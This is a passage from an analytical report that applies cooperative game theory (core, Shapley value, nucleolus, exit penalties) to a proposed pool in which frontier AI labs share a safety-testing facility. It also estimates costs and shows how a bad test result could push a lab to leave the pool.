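### When labs do not need the host

A frontier lab with its own data centres may be able to set up a pool without an outside host. Suppose there is no host H, one lab alone makes nothing, any two labs together make 80, and all three make 100. The third lab adds only 20, perhaps because the labs share less test material when more competitors can see it.

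Now no division is in the core. Each pair of labs would need at least 80 between them. Those three requirements add up to 240 and count each lab twice, so the three labs would need at least 120 in total, but they have only 100. If they split the 100 equally, any two of them receive 66.67 and could make 80 by leaving the third out. If A and B then take 40 each, C can offer A 45 to switch partners and keep 35 for itself. B can then make a similar offer to C, and the bargaining may never end.

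The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved separately in the 1960s, gives a test for whether the core is empty. Each group gets a weight between 0 and 1 so that, for every player, the weights of the groups that include it add up to 1. A weight can be thought of as the fraction of its time that a group spends working together. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such set of weights, the weighted sum of the groups' values is no more than the value of the full group. Here, a weight of ½ on each pair gives ½ × (80 + 80 + 80) = 120, which is more than the full group's 100, so the core is empty. It would be non-empty if the full group could make at least 120.

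A pool can hold together even if its core is empty. Starting a rival pool takes time and money, and if it cost a pair of labs at least 13.33, no pair would gain by leaving an equal split. An exit penalty could make up part of that cost. The labs could also give an independent host control of a facility that they cannot easily copy. If the pool then made 80 with two labs and 100 with three, the core would contain every division that gave each lab between 0 and 20. The host would receive at least 40 of the 100, which the labs would lose unless the host agreed to return it.

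A pool without a host can also be stable if its costs and benefits scale smoothly. Yu and colleagues proved that the core is never empty for their data centre operators, who share a solar plant and have no indispensable partner. To calculate each operator's share, the researchers multiply its electricity demand in each hour by the amount that one more unit of demand in that hour would add to the group's total, then sum the results over all hours. In their example, the three operators receive $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461 million.

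This method would save a designer a lot of work, because it requires only one calculation, for the full group. The Shapley value requires a value for every possible group, and a host and six labs can form 127 of them. But Yu and colleagues assume that half a solar plant costs half as much as a whole one. That isn't true of a secure building, so their method would suit rented computing better than the facility itself.

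### Estimating the values for real labs

A formula can calculate the value of all 127 groups from estimates of each lab's benefit, the cost of a facility for different numbers of labs, and how much the labs would interfere with one another. These are easier to estimate than the groups' values, which the six labs would mostly guess if asked directly. A lab's benefit should count only what it gains beyond its best testing arrangement without the pool. Most of that benefit may be money saved if the lab would otherwise build its own facility, but a lab that would otherwise skip the tests gains from what they reveal.

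Published cost figures mostly cover running the models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) used public prices to estimate that long AI research tasks cost an average of $89.90 each with Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.50 with GPT-5.5, which scored almost as well (0.772 against 0.790). A full run of a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards cost $3,272 with Claude Fable 5 and $43 with the cheapest model, according to *EarthVerse* (2026). The choice of model alone can therefore make testing many times more expensive.

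Safety benchmarks can cost far less than a secure facility. *Risky-Bench* (2026) reports spending about $1,500 to test seven AI agents roughly 1,000 times each, though the prices and token counts it lists imply about $2,400.

The cost of testing also depends on the software around the model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a comparison in which the cost of running identical tasks varied 33-fold across AI agent set-ups. In another case, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% of web tasks right, while a different agent with a different model cost $171 and got 42%. A designer who estimated costs by multiplying the number of tests by an average price could be wrong by a factor of ten.

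Repeating tests shows how reliable an agent is, but it raises the cost. One agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The $40,000 set of tests covers nine models once, so running it eight times would cost about $320,000. The 60 million in the invented example would still pay for 187 of these eight-run sets a year, so most of the facility's cost would have to come from secure buildings, specialist staff and much longer tests. There is far less public data on those costs.

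AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability, so a pool might spend its savings on longer tests. Its bill would not fall, but its members would learn more about their models, and the estimate of their benefits should include that added knowledge.

The right price for computing depends on what else a lab would do with it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. If a test takes machines away from customers, the public price is a fair guide to the lost revenue. If it takes them from research, it delays the next model, and that delay is much harder to price. Using machines that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than their electricity.

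Prices also fall quickly. According to the FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. A five-year plan based on today's prices would greatly overstate the cost of repeating today's tests, though new models will need harder tests. Labs could also save money without a pool by publishing full test records in a common format, so that others need not pay to repeat the same runs. Estimates of the pool's value should exclude those savings.

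### Which errors matter most

An error in the facility's cost is fairly harmless in the original example. If the facility cost 75 instead of 60, the total would fall from 90 to 75. The Shapley value would give 25 to H, 20 to lab A, 16.67 to lab B and 13.33 to lab C, which is still in the core. Each lab would lose only 2.5 from this 25% overrun.

False reports are a bigger problem. If lab A reports a benefit of 48 when its true benefit is 60, the calculation lowers its share from 22.5 to 17.5, so it pays 48 − 17.5 = 30.5 instead of 37.5. Lab A saves 7, while H loses 5 and labs B and C lose 1 each. Every lab has the same reason to understate its benefit. Estimates based on booked hours and published prices would be cruder than the labs' own figures but harder to manipulate.

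If the host calculates what each member adds, it may also have reasons to lie. Patanè proposes random audits. If an audit always detects a false report and cancels its effect, the penalty must be at least (1 − p)/p times what the host could gain from the lie, where p is the chance of an audit. The penalty must therefore be at least equal to the gain if audits happen half the time, and at least nine times the gain if they happen one time in ten.

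A small error in estimating crowding can change whether the pool appears stable. In the full facility, the last lab added 10 and its Shapley value was 11.67. If it had added 12.22 or more, the Shapley value would be in the core, so an error of just over 2 in a total of about 90 would lead the designer to the wrong conclusion. Launch calendars and booking records would help measure crowding. An auction of the busiest weeks would also help, because the bids would show what a slot is worth to the lab that gives it up.

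Sakr and colleagues, in their paper on uncertain revenue, offer a way to calculate how much forecast error a pool can tolerate. The calculation starts from a division in the core, where m is the smallest amount by which any group's share exceeds what it could make by itself. Each group with s players and value v, in a pool with n players and total value V, is assigned the number s + (n − 2s)(v + m)/V, except the full group, which is assigned 0. The tolerance is m divided by the largest of these numbers, or V/n if that is smaller. The pool stays stable if each lab's benefit differs from its forecast by no more than this tolerance.

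In the original example, the nucleolus has a smallest margin of 20. The three labs without H give the largest result, 3 − 2 × 20/90 = 2.56, so the tolerance is 20/2.56, or about 7.8. In the full facility, the smallest margin is 5 and the tolerance is only about 1.7. If each lab's benefit had a standard deviation of 3, the test would guarantee at least a 62% chance of stability in the original example but no minimum chance in the full facility. The test is cautious, so the true chances could be higher.

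The 62% figure also depends on the assumption that the labs' benefits vary independently. Sakr and colleagues defend this assumption for telecom services because those services often have separate users. It is less convincing for AI labs, since one serious accident or a new law could change the value of testing for all of them at once.

The most serious mistake would be to misjudge whether the labs need the host. If they do, some division of the pool's value is always in the core as long as extra members do not reduce the total, but if they can do without the host, there may be no such division, even if the designer's other estimates are accurate. Before calculating any shares, a designer should ask each lab how much it would cost and how long it would take to build a comparable facility, alone or with one partner.

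## Computing the entry fee, exit penalty and compensation

In Sakr and colleagues' October 2025 paper, a regulator recalculates the membership and the charges at the start of every period, called a decision epoch, which lasts a year in the simulations. The regulator looks at last year's group, the capacity that group left behind and each player's current outside option, then chooses this year's group and calculates who owes what to whom. No charges apply in the first year, because nobody has yet joined late or left.

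### The calculation in order

The regulator starts by listing the candidate groups. A group without the host is worth nothing, so only groups that include the host are listed. With three labs, there are eight such groups, from the host alone to the full pool.

For each candidate, the regulator finds the capacity that makes revenue minus cost as large as possible. The cost depends on the capacity inherited from last year:

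cost = d × (units added) − κ × (units sold) + γ + d′ × (hours in the year) × (units in use)

Here d is the purchase price of a unit of capacity, κ is its resale price and d′ is the hourly cost of maintaining it. The fixed charge γ pays for technicians, and the group owes it only if it changes its capacity. (The paper claims to prove that this cost is a convex function of capacity, the kind for which standard solvers reliably find the best choice. The fixed charge makes that false, because even the smallest change costs γ more than no change. A regulator should work out the best change and then compare it with leaving the capacity alone.)

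The regulator next uses the Shapley value to divide the candidate's value among its members. It then checks that the division is *strongly stable*, meaning that it is in the core and no member could earn more from its outside option.

The charges are based on comparing the candidate group with last year's group. Let x be what a player would get this year if last year's group continued, y what it would get in the candidate group, and o the value of its outside option. Both x and y use this year's demand, so a lab that leaves in a bad year is not charged for the bad year itself.

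| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Compensation for a player who stays | max(x − y, 0) |
| Budget balance | entry fees + exit penalties = total compensation |
| Condition for joining | y − entry fee ≥ o |
| Condition for leaving | o − exit penalty ≥ x |

Sakr and colleagues meet the last two conditions by charging each player who moves a fraction of what it gains. A *slack parameter* sets the fraction. If e is the fraction collected, between 0 and 1, then:

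entry fee = e × (y − o)

exit penalty = e × (o − x)

The budget balances only if e equals the total compensation divided by the total gains of everyone who joins or leaves. If that ratio is above 1, the gains cannot cover the losses and the regulator rejects the candidate. Among the candidates that pass every test, the regulator picks the one with the highest total value.

The exit penalty can therefore never exceed the leaver's gain, so, as Sakr and colleagues acknowledge, the slack parameter does not change who joins or leaves. It only sets how much of the gain the moving player keeps.

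### What lab C would pay to leave

In the invented pool of a host H and labs A, B and C, the full group is worth 90 (in millions of dollars a year, as before). Suppose C has an attractive outside option and the others have none. Without C, the group is worth 50. H, A and B can produce this value only if all three take part, so the Shapley value gives each of them a third of the 50.

| Player | Share with C | Share without C | Loss |
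|---|---|---|---|
| H | 32.5 | 16.67 | 15.83 |
| A | 22.5 | 16.67 | 5.83 |
| B | 19.17 | 16.67 | 2.5 |
| Total | 74.17 | 50 | 24.17 |

C's share in the full pool is 15.83. If its outside option is 45, it gains 29.17 by leaving, which is enough to cover the 24.17 that the others lose. The fraction e is 24.17/29.17, or about 0.83. C pays 24.17 and keeps 20.83, which is 5 more than its share in the pool, so it still leaves. H, A and B end the year as well off as if C had stayed.

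If C's outside option is 30, it gains only 14.17 by leaving the full group, where it gets 15.83. That gain is 10 less than the losses, so the regulator has to reject the group without C. It also has to reject the full group, because C would do better outside it. Any other group would require A, B or H to leave for nothing. No group passes, and the rules don't specify what happens next.

The members could keep C in the pool themselves by raising its share to 30. This would reduce the others' payoff by 14.17, less than the 24.17 they would lose if C left. The new division would still be in the core, where C can receive up to 40. The decision to use the Shapley value regardless of outside options prevents this change. A contract could avoid the problem by letting the members adjust the shares before the regulator gives up.

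### When an exit can be financed

Both cases follow from comparing C's gain from leaving with the loss to the players who stay. Those players had 90 − 15.83 between them and now have 50, so they lose 40 − 15.83, which is C's added value minus its share. C gains its outside option minus the same share. The share cancels out, so C's gain covers their loss if and only if its outside option is at least its added value of 40.

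Sakr and colleagues do not state this rule, but it follows from their conditions for any lab and any way of dividing the value, as long as everyone who stays loses. The rule is sensible from the labs' point of view, because C can buy its way out only if it earns more elsewhere than it adds to the pool. It does not account for harm to the public from weaker testing.

C's exit penalty equals the 24.17 it pays the pool in one year's dues. The facility costs 60 with or without C, so if C leaves, the other members lose exactly that payment.

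The compensation is only one year's dues, however long the pool was meant to last. The following year, the regulator starts from the group without C, finds that nobody has joined or left, and orders no compensation. If C left with three years to run and nothing else changed, the others would lose 72.5 and receive 24.17. To cover the whole loss, a designer would have to calculate the compensation over the remaining years of the investment, and calculate C's gain over the same years.

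If C's outside option is between 15.83 and 40, C wants to leave but cannot finance its exit. A larger share for C would narrow this range but widen another lab's. The three labs add 60, 50 and 40 to the full pool, or 150 in total, and their shares cannot exceed 90 in total even if the host takes nothing. The three ranges must therefore add up to at least 60, the cost of the facility. No division chosen in advance can close all three, so the shares would have to be adjusted to the outside options once the labs know them.

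Two labs can sometimes finance an exit together that neither could finance alone. Suppose A's outside option is 50, B's is 42 and C has none. Neither A nor B could leave alone, because each adds more to the pool (60 and 50) than its outside option is worth. If both leave, the facility can no longer cover its costs, and H and C lose their combined 48.33. A and B together gain 50.33, which is enough to cover that loss. The regulator would collect 26.41 from A and 21.93 from B to compensate H and C for the year, and the pool would close.

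No division of the pool's 90 could have prevented this, because keeping both labs would take 92. The outcome makes sense on private payoffs alone, but a regulator that cared about safety would want a further test before approving the closure of a testing facility, and the scheme does not include one.

### What a new lab pays

If C joins H, A and B instead of leaving them, every existing member's share rises. Nobody needs compensation, so C pays no entry fee, only its normal dues of 24.17 a year.

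The same is true of any convex game in which the members use the Shapley value, because existing members never lose when someone joins. Entry fees can therefore arise only if the game is not convex. In one 2025 simulation run, a provider paid a fee to join in the second year because its arrival reduced another provider's share. If no other provider joined or left that year, the fee is further evidence against the paper's claim that the game in each period is convex.

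Crowding is the most likely reason for an entry fee in a testing pool. In the earlier example of a full facility, the pool is worth 80 with two labs and 90 with three. The Shapley value is outside the core in that example, so the nucleolus is the better division to try. It gives each lab 15 and the host 50 when there are two labs, and each lab 5 and the host 75 when there are three.

The two existing labs lose 10 each when the third joins, so the entry fee would have to be 20, but the newcomer's whole share is only 5. The regulator would therefore turn the newcomer away, even though the pool would be worth 10 more with it. This happens because most of the benefit goes to the host, which gains 25 and contributes nothing. If the host had to compensate the two labs, it could pay them 20 and still be 5 better off.

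The same problem arises when a lab leaves a crowded facility. Suppose the third lab, which adds only 10, has an outside option of 12. If it left, the host would lose 25 and the other two labs would gain 10 each. The leaver would gain only 7, too little to cover the host's loss, so the regulator would reject the exit even though it would make the players 2 better off as a group. When some of those who stay gain from an exit, the leaver's outside option must cover its added value plus everything they gain, here 10 + 20 = 30.

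A designer could fix both cases by collecting from every player who gains when the membership changes. Sakr and colleagues collect only from players who join or leave.

The timing of payments can also give a lab a reason to delay joining. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (Lim, 2026) studies what happens if each player receives its added value when it joins. In the main example, lab A would get nothing for joining H alone and 60 for joining last, so it would wait. Lim proves that such payments reward waiting in every convex game except those in which a player adds the same amount whoever else has joined. The Shapley value itself is still in the core, so the problem is the order of payments that leads to it.

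Lim's remedy is to choose a division for every possible group and, each time someone joins, to pay every member the change in its share. When C joins the other three, it would get 15.83, H another 15.83, A 5.83 and B 2.5, which together make up the 40 that C adds. C would end with 15.83 whatever its place in the order. The yearly shares in Sakr and colleagues' scheme work in much the same way. Dividing the newcomer's contribution by a cruder rule can backfire. In Lim's example of a game where two players create all the value, splitting what is left equally among existing members gives something to a third player who adds nothing, and the productive pair would do better alone. (The players in this model can delay but must all join in the end, so it has no exit penalties.)

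Construction costs again give labs a reason to wait. The telecom scheme charges the full cost of new capacity in the year the group buys it, so a lab that joins a year later avoids that bill. Construction costs could also prevent the pool from being built. If the facility in the main example cost 100 to construct on top of its 60 a year to run, the full pool would be worth −10 in the first year, and a regulator looking only at that year would reject it. Over five years it would be worth 350. The host could avoid both problems by borrowing the money and spreading the cost across the yearly dues.

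### The 2026 version

The revised scheme, *Co-Investment in Mobile Edge Computing with Infrastructure Update and Dynamic Participation* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), has no outside options. It suggests the nucleolus in place of the Shapley value, and it reverses the limit on the exit penalty:

| | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for joining | y − entry fee ≥ o | y − entry fee ≥ 0 |
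| Condition for leaving | o − exit penalty ≥ x | x − exit penalty ≤ 0 |
| Limit on the exit penalty | At most o − x, the leaver's gain | At least x, the share it gives up |
| Compensation | Covers the loss | Covers the loss or more |

Sakr and colleagues calibrate the exit penalty against the share a leaver gives up. The value of that share used to be the maximum penalty and is now the minimum, so a leaver loses its share and also pays at least the same amount again. The penalty has no upper limit because any money left over can go to those who stay.

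The nucleolus gives C 20 in the full pool and each of the others 23.33. After C leaves, the others get 16.67 each, a combined loss of 20. A penalty of 20 meets the floor and covers the losses. The floor and the losses are equal because the nucleolus happens to give C half of what C adds to the pool. Under the Shapley value, the floor would be 15.83, and the penalty would have to rise to 24.17 to cover the losses.

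The 2026 rules do not consider what C could earn elsewhere, but C would. If it could weigh the penalty against its outside option, the two versions would compare as follows:

| C's outside option | 2025 rules | 2026 rules, with a penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stays and gets 15.83 | Stays and gets 20 |
| 30 | Wants to leave but cannot cover the losses | Stays and gets 20, because leaving would bring only 10 |
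| 45 | Leaves and keeps 20.83 | Leaves and keeps 25 |

The middle row matters most. Under the newer rules, C has a reason to stay when its outside option is 30, provided that somebody can make it pay the exit penalty. It leaves only if its outside option is above 40, the same threshold as before. A penalty above 20 would hold C even when it was worth more elsewhere. With a penalty of 40, for example, C would stay unless it could earn more than 60 outside the pool. A penalty that high would keep the pool together, but a lab that foresaw it might not join.

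A deeper problem with the formal model is that nobody in it has a reason to leave. Adding a provider never makes a group worth less, because the group can give the newcomer no capacity. The algorithm chooses the feasible group with the highest value. Once everyone has joined, keeping everyone needs no transfers and is at least as good as any alternative, so apart from ties, no one should ever leave or owe an exit penalty.

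Yet Sakr and colleagues report that participation varied from year to year in their simulations, and that this raised the total. The published rules do not account for this result. The simulated fixed groups may have left out some providers, or the code may apply a condition that the paper omits. The researchers have released their code, so anyone planning to adapt the scheme can and should check it before relying on the results.

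### What the telecom simulations found

The 2025 simulations of an operator and five providers used 20 runs and four ranges of values for the outside option. They compared a group with fixed membership and capacity, a group with fixed membership that could change its capacity each year, and the full scheme, in which membership and capacity could both change.

Flexible membership did better than fixed membership only when outside options were high. In one such run, the fixed groups had only the operator and one provider, while four providers joined the flexible scheme in the fourth year. When outside options were very high, no fixed group formed, but a small flexible group formed in some years.

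The fixed group with adjustable capacity won at low outside options, probably because its members judged the investment by their total over five years and would put up with a year in which they could have earned more elsewhere. Under the flexible scheme they decided one year at a time, so a single bad year could drive them out. (The comparison may flatter the fixed groups a little. Adding up five years of outside options in advance takes knowledge that the players are not supposed to have.)

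With moderate outside options, the share of runs in which each player took part was:

| Player | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network operator | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Provider 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Provider 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Provider 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Provider 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Provider 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |

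Demand fell in the third year, and three of the five providers were present in only a fifth of the runs, even though exit penalties were in force throughout. Most of these providers came back when demand recovered. In the one run the paper describes in detail, two of them left in the third year and rejoined in the fourth without paying an entry fee, because their return made everyone better off. This is harmless for a video service, but a lab that skipped shared testing in a lean year might release a model before it came back.

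The operator was missing from 60% of the runs in the fifth year. According to the paper, the operator never pays fees or penalties because the others need its equipment. In a testing pool, a host that closed the facility would do more damage than any lab that left, so a contract should probably charge the host for leaving too.

The resale price of capacity made little difference to the results, probably because a unit in the 2026 version costs $10.94 to buy and about $197 a year to maintain. A telecom group that loses a member can shrink and save nearly all the cost of the spare capacity. A secure building with specialist staff is harder to shrink, so the members who stay would lose more than in these simulations.

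The 2026 simulations kept the operator in the group throughout and compared four schemes, with membership and capacity each either fixed or flexible. Total earnings were highest when both were flexible and lowest when both were fixed. The operator alone did better with flexible capacity and fixed membership than with the reverse. Sakr and colleagues attribute this to new members being unable to correct a facility of the wrong size. A testing pool may likewise gain more from adjusting its capacity than from letting labs come and go. However, the ranking by total earnings is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where a fixed group with flexible capacity did best when outside options were low, because the 2026 model in effect sets outside options to zero.

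The algorithm took about four minutes per year for an operator and five providers. The computation roughly doubles or more with each extra player, but a pool of frontier labs would be small enough to keep it manageable.

Patanè's model of daily membership has no entry fees or exit penalties. A provider that leaves suspends its use of the equipment but keeps its ownership stake, and the contract can reserve part of the income for all owners, active or not. A testing pool could separate use from ownership in the same way, so that a lab that stopped sending models for testing would remain a part-owner and its money would stay in the facility. Patanè's simulations tested only the value of the daily choices, not the contract.

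In the main three-year run, flexible membership earned 12.4% more than keeping all five providers in, although it was behind until day 473. It came out ahead in 28 of 30 three-year runs but only 22 of 30 one-year runs. The gain became a loss when capacity was ample or the order of decisions was reversed, and it shrank to about 1% when a few services started out far more popular than the rest.

The gain came largely from keeping providers out, with about 2.5 of the five active on average. On 998 of the 1,095 days in the main run, whichever providers were members, at least one provider's decision rule would have had it join or leave. Keeping providers out may be acceptable for a telecom operator with too little equipment, because the capacity goes to the services that use it best. But a testing pool would fail at its main task if it left out half the frontier labs on a typical day, however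 much it earned.

All three sets of simulations measure a scheme's success by its payoff. None reports results for the same pool with and without exit penalties, which would show how many members the penalties kept. The 2025 participation figures come closest, but they include no results without penalties, and because the penalty is capped, there is little reason to expect those results would differ.

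*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models four countries that join or leave a climate treaty one at a time. Pollution harms three of the four. Countries outside the treaty still benefit when its members cut emissions, much as labs outside a testing pool benefit from its work.

With no exit charge, every sequence ended in an agreement between two countries. The unharmed country had the most to gain by leaving, at 1.424 for quitting the full agreement. When the exit charge was at least that much, no country left any group, and the full agreement became stable. Grabisch and colleagues' charge works because it is fixed in advance and is not reduced to match the leaver's gain.

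The exit charge did much less to bring countries in. The full agreement formed only if the unharmed country happened to join first, which had a probability of about 19%. Otherwise, two harmed countries joined and the process stopped, because the remaining countries did better outside. The charge could not change this because it applies only to countries that have joined. The model also makes the charge look more effective by assuming that countries ignore it when they decide whether to join. A lab would take it into account, since its lawyers would read the exit terms before it signed.

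## When outside options change without warning

So far, each lab has had one outside option a year, and the regulator has learned it before setting the charges. The value of a frontier lab's real alternatives can change within weeks, by more than the whole pool is worth. That value can also depend on the pool's test results and on which other labs leave. A characteristic function gives each group one fixed value, so it cannot represent these changes or dependencies.

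### What a month's delay could cost

Revenue figures from autumn 2026 give a rough idea of how much money is at stake when a launch slips. OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time between July and September, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's grew by 45% to $16.8 billion (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026).

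If new models drive some of this growth, a launch that slips by a month postpones that part of the growth by a month:

lost revenue = share of growth that depends on the launch × monthly rise in revenue × months until the lab catches up

Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, up from about $3.9 billion a month in the second, so monthly revenue was rising by about $580 million each month. The low estimate below assumes that the launch causes a tenth of that growth and that the lab catches up after one month. The high estimate assumes half of the growth and six months to catch up.

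| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Monthly rise in revenue | About $370 million | About $580 million |
| Cost of a month's delay, low estimate | $37 million | $58 million |
| Cost of a month's delay, high estimate | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

The range is wide because the share of growth that depends on any one launch is a guess. A lab would also lose less profit than revenue, because it would spend less on computing to serve customers. But even the low estimate for Anthropic is more than twice the $24.17 million that lab C pays to leave the invented pool, and almost two thirds of the $90 million that the whole pool is worth in a year.

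How long a lead lasts gives another estimate of the cost of delay. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. If a new model earns extra money only while it is ahead, and rivals catch up just as fast whether or not it is on sale, a month's delay costs between 6% and 11% of what the lead would have earned, or $56 million to $109 million for a lead worth $1 billion. PitchBook adds that the cost of switching to another supplier does not fade in the same way. A lab with settled customers can therefore wait longer than a lab that is trying to win them.

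These estimates can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That adds about $830 million to monthly revenue, which would lift the low estimate from $58 million to $83 million. Yet *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company also warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply. OpenAI's strong quarter followed a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A pool that updated its estimates once a year would have missed that change in growth.

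Large computing contracts also improve a lab's outside option by making it easier for the lab to run its own tests. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $9 billion a month.

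The contracts also make a delay harder to bear because the bills leave the lab with less cash to wait with. The lab would owe those bills even without a delay, so they are not a cost of the delay itself. Much depends on whether the lab can use the machines for something else in the meantime. Gan cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

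### Leaving after a bad test result

Suppose lab C's outside option is normally worth $10 million, below its share of $15.83 million. The pool then finds a problem in C's new model, and its rules require C to delay the launch by a month. Outside the pool, C could launch at once. If the delay would cost C $58 million, its outside option rises from $10 million to $68 million. C can then pay the exit penalty of $24.17 million and end up $28 million better off than if it had stayed.

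A shorter delay would have the same effect. With that penalty, C leaves if its outside option is above 40. At $58 million a month, a delay of about 16 days would raise that option from 10 to 40.

If a test threatened C's launch in one year out of ten, C's average outside option would be 15.8, just under its share. A designer who looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that C never had a reason to leave.

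In their simulations, Sakr and colleagues draw each outside option at random, so a provider's temptation to leave does not depend on what happens inside the group. But in a testing pool, the most serious finding may give a lab its strongest reason to leave. The pool would then lose members when its work mattered most to the public.

A planned stock market listing could add to the pressure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft registration for a listing, which would depend on market conditions. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's product releases. The Straits Times reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any listing until 2027. If a delayed launch reduced that valuation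 by 0.1%, the loss would be $1.25 billion, about 14 times the yearly value of the invented pool.

Labs may leave less often than these sums suggest. A lab that left days after a bad result would alarm customers, investors and governments if they heard about it, and the lost business could easily exceed $58 million. The lab might also prefer to fix the problem before it caused an accident. A pool that could not delay a launch would give labs much less reason to leave, though its tests would also achieve less.

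Leaving hurts a lab's reputation only if people find out, so the pool should announce departures promptly and say when it last tested the lab's models. It should also watch for labs that stop booking tests for their most capable models, or ask about the exit terms soon after a result, because they may already have better alternatives than the designer assumed.

Keeping C in the pool at its current share would require a penalty of at least 52.17. The members could raise C's share to 40, the most it can receive without leaving the others worse off than they would be on their own, but they would still need a penalty of 28. The labs' combined profits would be higher if C left, so a penalty that keeps it in is justified only if weaker testing would harm the public by more than 28.

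### When one exit triggers another

One lab's departure can lead a lab that would have stayed to leave too. In the earlier example, C left because its outside option was 45. Now suppose B's outside option is 18, slightly less than its share of 19.17. When C leaves, B's share falls to 16.67, so B would rather leave too. H and A cannot cover the cost of the facility alone, so the pool would close.

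Under the October 2025 rules, B can neither stay nor leave:

| | B stays without C | B leaves as well |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | B's share in the new group is at least its outside option | B's outside option, less any exit penalty, is at least its share in last year's group |
| Figures | 16.67 is less than 18 | 18 is less than 19.17, even with no penalty |
| Result | Fails | Fails |

C cannot stay either, because its share is far below its outside option. No group passes the tests. Sakr and colleagues say that the host must then keep last year's capacity running, but they do not say who would use it or pay for it. The bill for this facility would be 60.

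The fault lies in the stability test, which compares B's outside option with its share before compensation. B is due 2.5 in compensation for C's departure, which would bring it back to 19.17. The repair is to count that money:

share + compensation ≥ outside option

B then passes the test. C pays 24.17, as it did when B had no outside option, and H, A and B continue without loss. Sakr and colleagues may have intended something like this, since their compensation rule also covers any gap between a member's outside option and its new share. However, their stability test rejects every group with such a gap, so that part of the rule never takes effect.

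C gains 29.17 by leaving, and H and A need 21.67 of that, so at most 7.5 is left for B. If B's outside option were above 24.17, the repair would fail because 7.5 would not be enough to keep B in the pool.

The compensation covers only one year, so B wants to leave again in the second, when its share is still 16.67. Its gain of 1.33 is too small to compensate H and A for the 33.33 they would lose, so the regulator faces the same problem again. The members could prevent this by raising B's share to 18 and giving H and A 16 each. That division is in the core of the smaller pool, because H, A and B can produce the 50 only together.

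The effect of C's exit depends heavily on whether B stays. If B stays, the players have 50 inside the pool and 45 outside it, for a total of 95, compared with 90 when they were all together. If B leaves too, the total falls to 45 + 18 = 63. H, A and B would then be 56.17 worse off than before C left, and C's penalty of 24.17 would cover less than half of that loss. Before setting a penalty, a designer should therefore recalculate the shares after each likely exit and check whether anyone else would want to follow.

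### When a lab's alternative depends on the pool

C's outside option may depend on whether the pool survives. Suppose it is worth 45 if H, A and B continue to test together, but only 35 if the pool closes, because an accident at any lab would then be more likely and would hurt C's business too. An ordinary characteristic function cannot represent this because it gives each group only one value. Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the *partition function* in 1963, which gives each group a value for every way the other players might divide into groups.

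With an exit penalty of 24.17, C keeps 20.83 after leaving if the pool survives and 10.83 if it closes. Staying gives C 15.83, so it leaves only if it thinks the pool is more likely than not to survive. The repair that keeps B in the pool protects everyone who stays, but it also makes leaving safer for C.

C's outside option would instead get worse as the pool grew if large customers bought only from labs that the pool had tested. *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022) gives international trade as an example in which non-participants are worse off. A designer can find out which case applies by asking each lab what it would earn outside if the pool continued, and what it would earn if the pool closed. If the two answers would lead the lab to different decisions, a characteristic function is not enough.

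Economists have studied this kind of dependence most closely in climate treaties. They call a treaty *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) gives an example in which a country that cuts emissions bears a cost c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit b. Because b is less than c, no country cuts emissions alone. A group of k countries does so only if bk is at least c.

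The same arithmetic applies to labs. Suppose each lab's strict testing costs it 10 and gives each of six labs a benefit of 4, by making an accident that would damage the whole industry less likely. A group of three or more will test, and a smaller group will not.

| Labs in the group | Each member gets | A lab that leaves gets, if the others stay | A lab that leaves gets, if others follow until three remain |
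|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If each lab expects the others to stay, it gains 6 by leaving, and the group shrinks from six labs to three. It stops there because one more exit would end the testing. The six labs together then get 42, half of the 84 they would get if they all tested.

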